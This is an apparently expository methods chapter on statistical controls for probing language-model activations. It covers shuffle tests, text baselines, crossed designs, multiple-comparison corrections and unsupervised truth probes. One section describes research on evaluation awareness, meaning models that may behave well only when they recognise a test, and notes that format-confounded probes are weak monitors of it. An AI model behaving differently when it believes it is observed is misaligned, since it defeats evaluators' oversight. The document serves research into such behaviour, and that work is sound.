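In the previous section's eight prompts, the model refused people who wanted permission more often than people who wanted a plan. Suppose the four most-refused prompts (0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35) are about medication and the other four (0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10) are about money. Three of the medication prompts ask for permission, but only one of the money prompts does. Shuffling the permission and plan labels within each topic allows 4 × 4 = 16 groupings. The difference in refusal rates averages 0.106 across these groupings, but would average zero if the labels were shuffled without regard to topic. The uneven mix of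 topics therefore accounts for more than half of the observed difference of 0.1875. The researcher's grouping still gives the largest difference of the 16, but with so few prompts the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06.

*Taxonomy-aware distances between scholarly topic profiles via an exact simplex embedding* (2026) applies this method to length. It tests whether research topics that are close together in a published classification also have similar text embeddings, and reassigns embeddings only among topics in the same one of ten length bands. The chance that such a reassignment would match the classification as well as the original embeddings did was below 0.2%. This rules out coarse differences in length as an explanation, but shared vocabulary could still explain the result.

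*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) controls for position. It trains probes to recognise the kind of step a model is taking in its written reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts. If some kinds of step are common near the start and rare near the end, a probe could do well by recognising how far along the text is. The paper therefore scores its probe on Qwen3-8B separately within each fifth of the reasoning. The AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.97 in all five, so position can't account for much of the probe's performance.

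Matching on many attributes at once is harder because each bin then holds few items. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests whether categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, can be decoded from a small model's vectors for individual tokens. It matches tokens on frequency, length, vector size and several features of spelling. One control shuffles labels within these bins, and another replaces the real category with random tokens from the same bins. When a bin is empty, the paper relaxes the match, which is probably unavoidable but brings back some confounding. It also uses only 20 shuffles per category, so its p-values can't go below 0.048.

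A stratum in which every input has the same label contributes nothing to the test, so researchers should report how many inputs belong to strata with more than one label. If only 30 of 636 inputs do, a non-significant result means very little.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) tests whether, for example, stories about grief resemble one another across bereavement, career loss and break-ups more than they resemble stories about rage on related topics. None of its 48 tests, covering eight emotions in six models, survived correction for multiple testing. But there were only four stories per topic for each emotion, and the paper estimates that its tests had a 20% to 40% chance of detecting gaps of the size it observed for most emotions. The grief tests gave uncorrected p-values below 0.01 in two unrelated models. The 48 failures are therefore not evidence that models represent topic and not emotion.

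### Text-only baselines

Stratifying works for attributes that a researcher can put into bins. Wording is too varied for that, so the usual approach is to train and test a classifier on the text alone. The classifier should use the same labels and train/test split as the probe.

Researchers need several such classifiers because they can't know in advance which features of the text predict the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained four: one on single words, one on single words and adjacent pairs, one on sequences of three to five characters, and one on the number of characters alone. It used the best-performing one, the classifier trained on character sequences, as its baseline.

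Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, show how much difference the choice of baseline makes. They collected 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. These were the accuracies on held-out descriptions:

- probe trained on shuffled labels: 10.6%
- word counts: 54.6%
- probe on the model's token embeddings, before the first layer: 54.5%
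- probe on layer 11: 63.6%

The layer-11 probe scores 53 points higher than the shuffled-label baseline but only 9 points higher than word counts, so most of what looked like the model's knowledge of emotions was already available from the words. With 800 test descriptions, the 9-point gain is unlikely to be luck. A probe applied before the first layer scores about the same as word counts, which suggests that the gain comes from processing in the model's early and middle layers.

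The gain also varied between pairs of emotions. The probe beat word counts by 10.5 points at telling "furious" from "grateful", but did 1.1 points worse than word counts at telling "afraid" from "terrified". A claim that the model distinguishes ten emotions therefore has better support for some pairs than for others, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, turns this comparison into a rule: a probe counts as evidence about the model only by its margin over the strongest text baseline,

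$$\text{margin} = \text{accuracy of the probe} - \max_b\,(\text{accuracy of baseline } b).$$

Kazei asked small models 784 factual questions and trained probes on the activations just before the first word of the answer. The baselines used word counts, simple features such as length and the year mentioned, the subject area, and a label for the question's expected difficulty. In predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the probe beat the baselines by 3 points or less, which was within the noise. On obscure questions alone, it did 2.5 points worse than the baselines. A probe for whether a question concerned events after the model's training reached 98.2%, but text features reached 95.2%, mostly because the questions named a year.

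A small positive margin may come from selection alone. Kazei points out that the probe's score is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best of only four classifiers, so the margin will average slightly above zero even if the activations add nothing.

On other questions, though, the activations were clearly better predictors. Kazei's margin was 16.3 points for predicting whether Gemma 2 2B would refuse or make up an answer, and 21 to 25 points for predicting whether Llama 3.2 3B would answer correctly on two other question sets. On one of those sets, the margin was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and little higher for a Qwen model with more than twice as many parameters. So the margin depends on the model, and model size doesn't explain the differences.

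Probes also clearly beat text baselines in *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts requests into eight classes using three yes-or-no labels: whether fulfilling the request would require outside information, whether it would require further processing, and whether it would require a change to the outside world. For much of the data, the researchers wrote one request of each class for every scenario, so that the topic wouldn't reveal the class. Probes on four models got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the main test requests, compared with 83% to 86% for text baselines.

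They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is in the request. On these requests, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the text baselines 36% to 39%. Both fell a long way, so the probes had also relied partly on wording. But their lead over the baselines grew, which is good evidence that they had something else to rely on.

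A probe's margin over a text-only baseline depends on how strong the baseline is. The model computes its representation from the text, so the representation can't contain information about the label that the text lacks. A powerful enough text-only classifier could therefore match any probe. A given baseline rules out only the features it can pick up. A baseline built on word counts rules out vocabulary, one built on character counts rules out length, and one built on sentence embeddings rules out general similarity of meaning.

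A baseline that looks stronger can be less accurate. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) looked for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank questions from recalling facts to creating something new. Word counts identified the level with 73% accuracy and sentence embeddings with 62%, compared with about 17% for guessing. The paper's probes did better than both, but comparing them only with sentence embeddings would overstate their margin over the stronger baseline.

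In Zhao's study, the sentence-embedding models can serve as a baseline for the chat model. BGE-large identified the tier with 73% accuracy and the chat model with 62%, a margin of −11 points. This doesn't matter if the claim is that sentences in the same tier have similar meanings. It matters a good deal if the claim is that a chat model has an internal map of human states of mind. (The comparison is a little unfair to the chat model, since its vector came from the last token and its designers didn't train it to summarise sentences.)

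Text baselines have also weakened claims that models can report on their own internal states. In one published experiment, researchers derived two labels from a model's activations, showed the model example sentences with their labels, and asked it to label new ones. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) trained classifiers on the input embeddings alone, which no layer had yet processed, and these classifiers matched or beat the model's predictions. In a second experiment, the labels indicated whether the model's stored knowledge or a false statement in the prompt had more influence on its activations. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", again did as well as the models or better.

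Singh and colleagues also derived labels from a probe trained on shuffled data, which gave an arbitrary direction in the activations. The models could hardly predict these labels. We would expect this if the models had been relying on the meaning of the sentences, but an arbitrary direction may also be harder to learn from a few examples.

### Rival groupings of the same size

When a rival explanation is itself a grouping, the direct test is to run the same analysis on it and on the proposed grouping, then compare their scores. As in a random-partition test, the rival must match the proposed grouping in the number and sizes of its groups.

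For Zhao's sentences, a researcher could ask several people who haven't seen the tiers to rate how positive each sentence is. The researcher would then rank the 636 sentences by average rating, cut the list into seven groups of the same sizes as the tiers, and train the same probes on both sets of labels. The theory behind the tiers would gain support if they were clearly more decodable than the sentiment groups. If the sentiment groups were just as decodable, the results would give no reason to prefer the tiers as a description of how the representations are organised.

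The comparison can favor either the tiers or the rival property. Noisy ratings would make the rival look weaker than it is. The tiers also benefit because the sentences were written to fit them, and sentences written for one tier may share similar phrasing. But probes can easily find a broad property like sentiment, so a narrower property could be present even if it scores lower than the rival.

Checking how far the two groupings agree also helps, because if they agree almost perfectly, no analysis of the same inputs can show which one the model encodes. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) makes this check with the adjusted Rand index, comparing its grouping of 266 human values with one based on a different model and with an earlier taxonomy. Some categories, such as rigour, appeared in both models' groupings, while others split up.

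The most useful data are sentences whose tier and sentiment disagree. Zhao's example "Let's examine the possible causes of the issue piece by piece" is emotionally neutral but belongs to Clarity, the second-highest tier. A representation organised by sentiment should place it near the middle of the spectrum, and one organised by Zhao's tiers should place it near the top. Testing a few hundred such sentences would do more to distinguish the two explanations than running another thousand shuffles. The researcher could also test whether the tiers are still decodable among sentences that people rate as equally positive.

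### Crossed designs

Reanalysis cannot separate a property from a confound if the two always occur together. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B, with 250 questions for each. The deductive questions all came from one benchmark, the inductive ones from a second and the abductive ones (choosing the best explanation) from a third. A probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and none of 5,000 shuffles matched it. A probe that recognised only the benchmark would have done just as well.

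Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations whatever a linear regression could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation. But each benchmark contains only one kind of reasoning, so removing what the benchmark predicts also makes the average activations for the three kinds of reasoning nearly equal, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to find. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model encoded deduction perfectly. The study gives good reason to be cautious about the original 100% accuracy, but its data can't show that format explains it.

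A crossed design solves this by varying the property and the confound separately. The researcher would write prompts for each of the four types of advice-seeker on every topic, including people who want comfort about a mortgage and people who want a plan for coping with grief. Four types and four topics make 16 combinations, so a set of 192 prompts would have 12 of each.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used such a design to test whether language models can tell when they are being evaluated. This matters for safety because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during tests. Earlier studies had trained probes to distinguish test questions from ordinary requests. But test questions usually have numbered options and a standard layout, while ordinary requests look like chat.

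Devbunova, writing in March 2026, crossed context with format:

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests | real user requests, rewritten as test questions |
| **Casual format** | opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue comprehension test | opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats |

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the chat messages 113. To remove this clue, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and drew the same number of chat messages from each band, leaving 1,076 prompts of each kind. Devbunova had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite prompts, with instructions to keep the user's intent and not mention any evaluation. Some rewrites accidentally included an answer, and Devbunova removed these. Removing them raised the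 share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe labelled "evaluation" from 55%–70% to 94%–95%.

The activations came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova first trained probes in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from casual chat, and then trained other probes on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe at layer 24 gave the label "evaluation".

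| Training | Benchmark questions | Casual evaluation | Casual chat | Chat rewritten as test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe labelled 94.5% of the user requests rewritten in the layout of test questions "evaluation", and between 94.3% and 94.6% at the other layers Devbunova lists. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the same requests in a formal academic tone but left them as free text, the probe labelled almost none of them "evaluation". So the probe was responding to the layout of a test question rather than to length or formality.

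Training on all four kinds reduced the error on rewritten requests to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the activations contain information about context, which a probe can learn once format stops being a shortcut. Devbunova explicitly doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

The evidence for that surviving signal is weaker than it appears in the table. Devbunova tested the second probe on held-out prompts of the same four kinds used to train it, but tested the usual probe on two kinds absent from its training data. Also, both "ordinary use" cells come from ShareGPT, while neither "evaluation" cell does. A probe that detected the subjects of ShareGPT chats could produce the whole second row without any information about evaluation. Using several sources for each cell, and testing on a source left out of training, would help to show whether the probe detects evaluation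 or subject matter.

Devbunova acknowledges that the casual evaluation prompts are also a stand-in. They are single opening lines of dialogue, and it's hard to see how a person or a model could tell that such a line comes from a test, so the usual probe's 0% on them may not be a failure. The study also covers only one model and only linear probes.

The 94.5% is also hard to interpret because four lettered options are reasonable evidence that a request is a test, so models might recognise evaluations by their format. The result shows that the usual probe can't distinguish "this is a test" from "this is laid out like a test", which is a problem for using the probe as a monitor. The result doesn't show which of the two the model represents.

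*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) later used Devbunova's prompts to test whether the models themselves could tell evaluation from ordinary use. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had reached 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but scored 0.491 on these prompts. Several other models that had seemed good at spotting tests had mostly been spotting the format, and they also fell to about chance.

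Probes were more robust in a different experiment by Nayan and colleagues. When they rewrote questions about whether a model was under its developers' oversight, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but probes trained on the original questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. This suggests that the activations contain a signal that the models' answers don't reflect. However, the rewrites didn't vary format and context independently, so it's still unclear what the signal is.

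Matched pairs are a simpler form of crossed design. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task and are similar in style, length and topic, but one presents the task as a user's request and the other as part of a test. This removes most of the differences between benchmarks and chat. But some of the evaluation prompts mention a benchmark or test, so the probe might respond to those words. Wording is the hardest confound to match because the researcher has to express the property somehow. The best protection is to express it in many ways and hold some of them back for testing.

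### 141 hypotheses and a ladder of null models

Most studies use one or two of these controls. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, applied a series of them to models trained on gene activity in single cells, mainly scGPT. An AI agent proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how the models arrange genes internally. Many were about gene regulation, such as whether a gene lies close to the genes it switches on or off.

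The null models, from weakest to strictest, were:

1. **Shuffled features.** Each feature of the representation is reassigned at random among the genes. This destroys the arrangement but keeps each feature's range of values.
2. **Shuffled labels.** The labels saying which pairs of genes have a regulatory link are reassigned at random.
3. **Rewired neighbours.** Each gene keeps its number of near neighbours in the representation but gets different ones.
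4. **Shuffling within strata.** Labels move only among pairs of genes that are similarly connected and whose activity is similarly correlated across cells. Genes that are active together tend to have similar representations whether or not one regulates the other, so this plays the role that topic plays for text.
5. **All at once.** The result has to beat the 95th percentile of whichever null model gives the highest scores.

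About 40 of the 141 hypotheses gave results in the predicted direction. Roughly 27 of these beat the main null model chosen for them, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest test. Kendiukhov doesn't report how many failed at each null model in between, which would be hard to do because different hypotheses were tested against different ones.

The arrangement of genes contained significantly more loops than shuffled features did in 35 of 36 tests, covering 12 layers and three tissue datasets, but none of 24 tests was significant when the comparison was with rewired neighbours. The loops were real, but they depended entirely on which genes were neighbours and weren't a separate property of the space.

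Shuffling within strata weakened another result less. One measure of distance in the representation had improved the AUROC for identifying regulatory pairs by 0.017. Against the stratified null, the improvement shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets. About half of the apparent information about regulation was probably about which genes are active together.

Large effects were no more reliable than small ones. At least 15 hypotheses improved the AUROC by more than 0.03 but failed the strict controls. Kendiukhov's most robust result combined groups of neighbouring genes with a database of which genes activate or repress others. It improved the AUROC by 0.094 and beat its null models in all 22 tests. Adding more biological databases raised the improvement to as much as 0.134, but the share of tests that beat the null models fell at each step, eventually to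 zero. The null models also had some of the added information, so their scores rose too.

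## Correcting for a search over layers, measures and groupings

Kendiukhov's AI agent tested 141 hypotheses. If none were true and each were tested once at the 0.05 level, about seven would pass by chance. Most studies of language models also involve a search, though usually a less visible one. A researcher trains a probe at every layer, tries a few measures and versions of the grouping, and reports the combination that worked best.

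If $M$ independent tests each have a probability $\alpha$ of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^M.$$

If each layer of a 32-layer model is tested at 0.05 and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. With three measures and five versions of the grouping, there are 480 tests, and about 24 of them would come out positive by chance. Layers aren't independent, because each one adds an update to the output of the layer before, so the true chance for the 32 tests is below 81%, but this formula can't be used to calculate it.

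The earlier example with four kinds of advice-seeker has 200 test prompts and a 25% chance of guessing right. If the best of 32 layers reaches 32% accuracy, that layer tested alone has a p-value below 0.02. But if the layers were independent and all 32 probes were no better than guessing, there would still be about a 40% chance that the best one scored at least that high.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the expected maximum of $M$ chance scores grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The best of 32 independent useless probes averages about two standard errors above chance, and the best of 1,000 averages just over three. So a search over layers couldn't produce a score eleven standard errors above chance, but it could easily produce a margin of a few points over a text-only baseline, which is the size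 of margin that many claims about models depend on.

### The dead salmon

A well-known warning about such searches comes from brain imaging. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

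A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each one for changes in activity. Using a threshold of p < 0.001, Bennett and colleagues found 16 "active" voxels out of 8,064, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. About eight voxels would pass that threshold by chance. The analysis also smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels more alike, so false positives tend to form clumps that look like brain regions. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

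Corrections were already available in all the major software packages, but many researchers didn't use them. In a journal article about the same scan, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging papers from 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. The share was between 60% and 75% in each of five journals, but only 9 of 42 posters at one conference session had done so.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a copy of BERT with random weights. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, found the main directions of variation at each layer, and tested whether each direction correlated with the sentiment of the review. Several did at p < 0.05. The paper deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and it calls this the easy case because a correction would remove the result. Such a correction doesn't help when an effect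 is far above chance but no larger than in an untrained network.

### The max-statistic procedure

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 32 layers, each layer would need p < 0.0016, which takes at least 639 shuffles to reach. The correction works even if the layers are related, but it is too strict when they are nearly identical.

The max-statistic procedure avoids both problems by including the search in the shuffle test:

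1. List everything the search covers, including layers, measures and versions of the grouping. Run the analysis on the real labels and record the highest score, $M_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels once among the exchangeable units, and use this same shuffle for every layer.
3. Rerun the whole analysis on the shuffled labels, including any tuning and the choice of the best layer. Keep only the highest score, $M^{(b)}$.
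4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times.
5. Compute the permutation p-value as usual, counting the shuffles for which $M^{(b)}$ is at least as high as $M_{\text{obs}}$.

The test now compares the best layer for the real labels with the best layer for each set of shuffled labels, so both benefit equally from the search. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains why the maximum is the right score to keep. At least one test gives a false positive exactly when the highest chance score exceeds the threshold, so a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The same threshold applies to each layer, so a researcher can report every layer that passes it.

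Step 2 applies the same shuffle to every layer to preserve the similarity between layers. If all 32 layers gave identical scores, searching over them would give no advantage, and the maximum after each shuffle would equal the score of any single layer. Separate shuffles would treat the layers as independent and make the test too strict. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, shuffles whole images for the same reason.

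Correcting each layer first and then picking the best one still leaves the result inflated, as Gröger and colleagues found on simulated noise with similarity scores maximised over pairs of layers. Testing only the winning layer also fails to account for the search. Zhao chose layer 24 of the chat model using the real labels, then ran all 200 shuffles on that layer. A max-statistic test would have repeated the search over layers for every shuffle, although a result as strong as Zhao's would almost certainly have remained significant.

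Searches over measures need one more step, because pseudo-F is nearly always a larger number than accuracy and would set the maximum. The researcher can convert each score to its rank among the shuffled scores for the same measure, then take the highest rank. For a search over several groupings, step 2 should use the same shuffle for every grouping, so that each prompt's labels move together.

The procedure corrects only for the search. To rule out topic at the same time, the researcher can shuffle within topics in step 2.

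### False discovery rates and nested cross-validation

The max-statistic procedure controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive. This suits a paper with one main claim, such as "some layer of this model encodes the four types". It is a strict standard for a survey of 100 emotion categories, where the researcher expects many real findings and can accept a few false ones.

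In that case it usually makes more sense to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable rate. It then reports the $k$ findings with the smallest p-values. With 100 categories and $q$ = 0.05, a single finding would need p ≤ 0.0005, but 40 findings would need only p ≤ 0.02. About two of those 40 could be false, and nothing in the method identifies which ones.

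A study can use both corrections. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. They used the max-statistic procedure to correct for the search over layers within each pair, and controlled the false discovery rate across pairs.

Neither method estimates how well a probe works. Even when the effect is real, the best layer's measured accuracy is too high on average, because chance probably also raised its score. Nested cross-validation gives a fairer estimate. The researcher holds out some prompts, chooses the best layer by cross-validation on the rest, and tests that layer once on the held-out prompts. They repeat this with other prompts held out and average the results. The chosen layer may differ between rounds, so the average measures the accuracy of the whole procedure, not of any one layer.

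Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used this method to study when Qwen3-8B decides whether to speak in a group conversation. Before the model wrote any reasoning, probes predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a text-only baseline. The gap was smaller than the variation in either score. After the reasoning, the AUROC was 0.976. If Mendi and Bent had chosen the layer on their test data, the gap before the reasoning could have grown enough to suggest that the model had already decided.

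Another of their results shows why nominal chance can be the wrong baseline. With shuffled labels, probes for five types of conversation scored about 0.29 instead of the expected 0.20. Mendi and Bent sensibly treat 0.29 as the floor. They don't explain the difference, but a search over layers could account for it. With about 60 test items, the best score from 18 unrelated layers (every second layer of this model) would average roughly 0.29.

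### Circular analysis

A more serious problem arises when researchers use the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this double dipping in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They used brain scans of people who judged pictures of objects, and selected voxels that responded differently between any two conditions before splitting the data into training and test sets. A classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy.

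They then ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. They had selected the voxels before splitting the data, so the selection had already used the test data. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that finding had been a product of the circular analysis. Accuracy for the type of object had been exaggerated, but it remained significant at about 75%.

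Kriegeskorte and colleagues found that 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 included at least one circular analysis. They don't conclude that those papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not have depended on the circular analysis.

Correcting a search for multiple tests doesn't prevent bias in later tests on the same data. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used a corrected search to find a region that was more active in condition A than in condition D. The region was equally active in A and B, but a test on the same data found more activity in A than in B in 20 of 100 runs, instead of the expected five. The search had favoured voxels in which noise raised the response to A.

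Research on groupings is especially prone to circularity because clustering algorithms are designed to find groups that differ. Suppose a researcher draws 200 numbers from a single bell curve, splits them at the median and compares the halves with a t-test. The t-statistic will be about 19, although there is only one group. The same circularity occurs, less obviously, when a researcher notices that one cluster of activations contains mostly "comfort" prompts and moves some borderline prompts into the "comfort" type before running the test.

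The remedy is to test the grouping on new inputs:

1. Split the prompts into two sets, keeping prompts from the same template or source together.
2. Explore the first set freely and settle on a grouping.
3. Write a definition of each group that someone else could apply to a prompt by reading it.
4. Have someone label the second set using these definitions, without seeing the model's responses or activations.
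5. Run the planned test once on the second set.

An easy mistake in step 4 is to assign each new prompt to the cluster whose centre is closest to its activations, then test whether the activations differ between clusters. They will differ, because the activations determined the labels. Splitting 200 fresh numbers at the old median also gives a t-statistic of about 19.

### Why a two-dimensional picture isn't a test

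Papers often support a grouping with a coloured scatter plot made by t-SNE or UMAP, two algorithms that reduce high-dimensional data to two dimensions. Both are designed mainly to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. The sizes of clusters and the distances between them can therefore be misleading, and can change with the settings or the random seed. Either algorithm can also split a continuous set of points into separate clusters.

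Even an accurate plot has no null baseline. A reader can't see how separate the colours would look if the points were grouped by topic instead, or how many other plots the researcher tried. Such plots are useful for forming hypotheses, but the test should use the original activations.

### Searching without labels

Some methods look for structure in activations without labels, which seems to avoid the risk of fitting the researcher's own categories. The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to find out what a model knows even when its answers are false.

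CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts. For "Are cats mammals?", one text, $x^+$, ends with "Yes" and the other, $x^-$, ends with "No". The method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word itself is less of a clue. It then trains a linear probe $p$ to give each text a probability of being true, by minimising

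$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that truth is consistent in this way and that few other features in a language model are.

The tests covered six models and ten datasets. Across the five models that remained after excluding one that had trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Adding wrong answers to UnifiedQA's prompt lowered the model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%.

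(The formula doesn't specify which side of the probe means "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored both options and kept the better one. This is a small search too. With 400 test questions, random guessing would average 52% under this rule.)

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that the argument from consistency fails. For any yes-or-no feature $h$ of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter q, a probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$ makes both terms zero, so it fits perfectly. The formula therefore can't distinguish truth from an arbitrary partition of the questions. This proof doesn't establish that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments.

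In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of film review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They then ran CCS and two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, on activations from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. On the original prompts, all three methods identified whether the review was positive. On the altered prompts, their accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means instead recovered the random split between "Banana" and "Shed" with high accuracy. CCS's results depended on its random starting point, and many of its 50 runs identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

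Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so a CCS probe that detected only "Banana" would give both the same probability and fit badly. To fit well, a probe has to detect a combination, such as "Shed" with "positive" or "Banana" with "negative". Chinchilla's activations apparently contain such combinations in a form that a linear probe can use.

A second experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, and the methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text, which is a simpler explanation than the model tracking her beliefs. The prompt also introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so her opinion was a reasonable guide to what would come next.

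In the third experiment, which had no random marker, example questions in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers. This is better evidence of a practical problem with CCS than the results with added words, but weaker evidence against unsupervised methods in general.

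A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but the unsupervised methods had picked up whatever was most prominent. CCS and PCA also gave the same answers more often than their accuracies would predict, even though PCA doesn't use consistency. Scott Emmons had already noticed that PCA was about 97% as effective as CCS in the original results. Most of the success therefore probably came from pairing the texts rather than from the CCS formula.

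Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, in which case researchers could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many different groups, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth. Neither side has counted such features. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues put the chance that CCS would not directly help with alignment at over 95%, and the same chance for the wider family of consistency-based methods at 70%.

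More recent work hasn't solved the problem. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised methods and methods that generalise from easy examples to hard ones. None did reliably well on all three of the paper's realistic challenges.

Anyone who proposes a new unsupervised method can run the same kind of check by adding a random marker to the inputs and seeing whether the method detects it. They also need results from many random starting points, since some runs of CCS detected the added word and others didn't.

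### Preregistration

A shuffle test can correct only for the search that the researcher includes in it, so it can't account for groupings the researcher tried and forgot, or for an explanation that changed after the results came in. Preregistration helps by publicly fixing the prediction and the analysis before anyone sees the data.

In 2026, one researcher used it to test the theory that a small transformer's activations contain a feature if, and only if, the model needs that feature to predict the next token. The theory had seemed to fit earlier results on music, but the researcher had already seen those results when making the comparison. For two new kinds of data, the researcher put dated predictions in a public code repository before generating or downloading the data.

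The first test used paths through mazes. Choosing the next step requires the current position and the goal but not the starting point, so the theory implied that the starting point would be hard to decode. The researcher predicted that a probe on the trained model would beat one on an untrained model by no more than 0.10, but the margin was 0.15. Because the researcher had written the prediction down beforehand, they could not explain the result away by deciding that the starting point was useful.

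The researcher then revised the theory to allow models to carry forward information from distinct positions in the input, whether or not they need it. In the second test, on web server logs, the size of the first request in a session was decodable, as predicted, with a margin of 0.17. But a running count of large responses, which should have been absent under the revised theory, had a margin of 0.29. The count rises through a session, so the probe might have been decoding position instead. Controlling for position reduced the margin only to 0.22.

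The researcher hadn't planned the control for position, so preregistration didn't remove every later choice. The 0.10 threshold was also somewhat arbitrary. But readers can see that two of the three predictions failed, which gives them a much better idea of the theory's reliability than a list of only the results that fitted it.

For a claim about a grouping, a useful preregistration would include the prompts and their labels, the exchangeable unit, the score, and either a single layer or a rule for choosing one. It should also name the baselines and state what result would count against the claim. Preregistration doesn't make a weak test stronger. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands for formal testing, and preregistration allows exploration too. Researchers can search every layer and grouping on one set of prompts, then register the best candidate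 and test it on another set.

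## Testing whether a probe reads the model or learns the labels itself

The controls so far deal with what the inputs contain and how many analyses a researcher tried. The probe can also produce misleading scores. It is a small trained model, so it can learn which labels go with which inputs even when the activations represent the proposed grouping no differently from an arbitrary one.

### What a linear probe can fit

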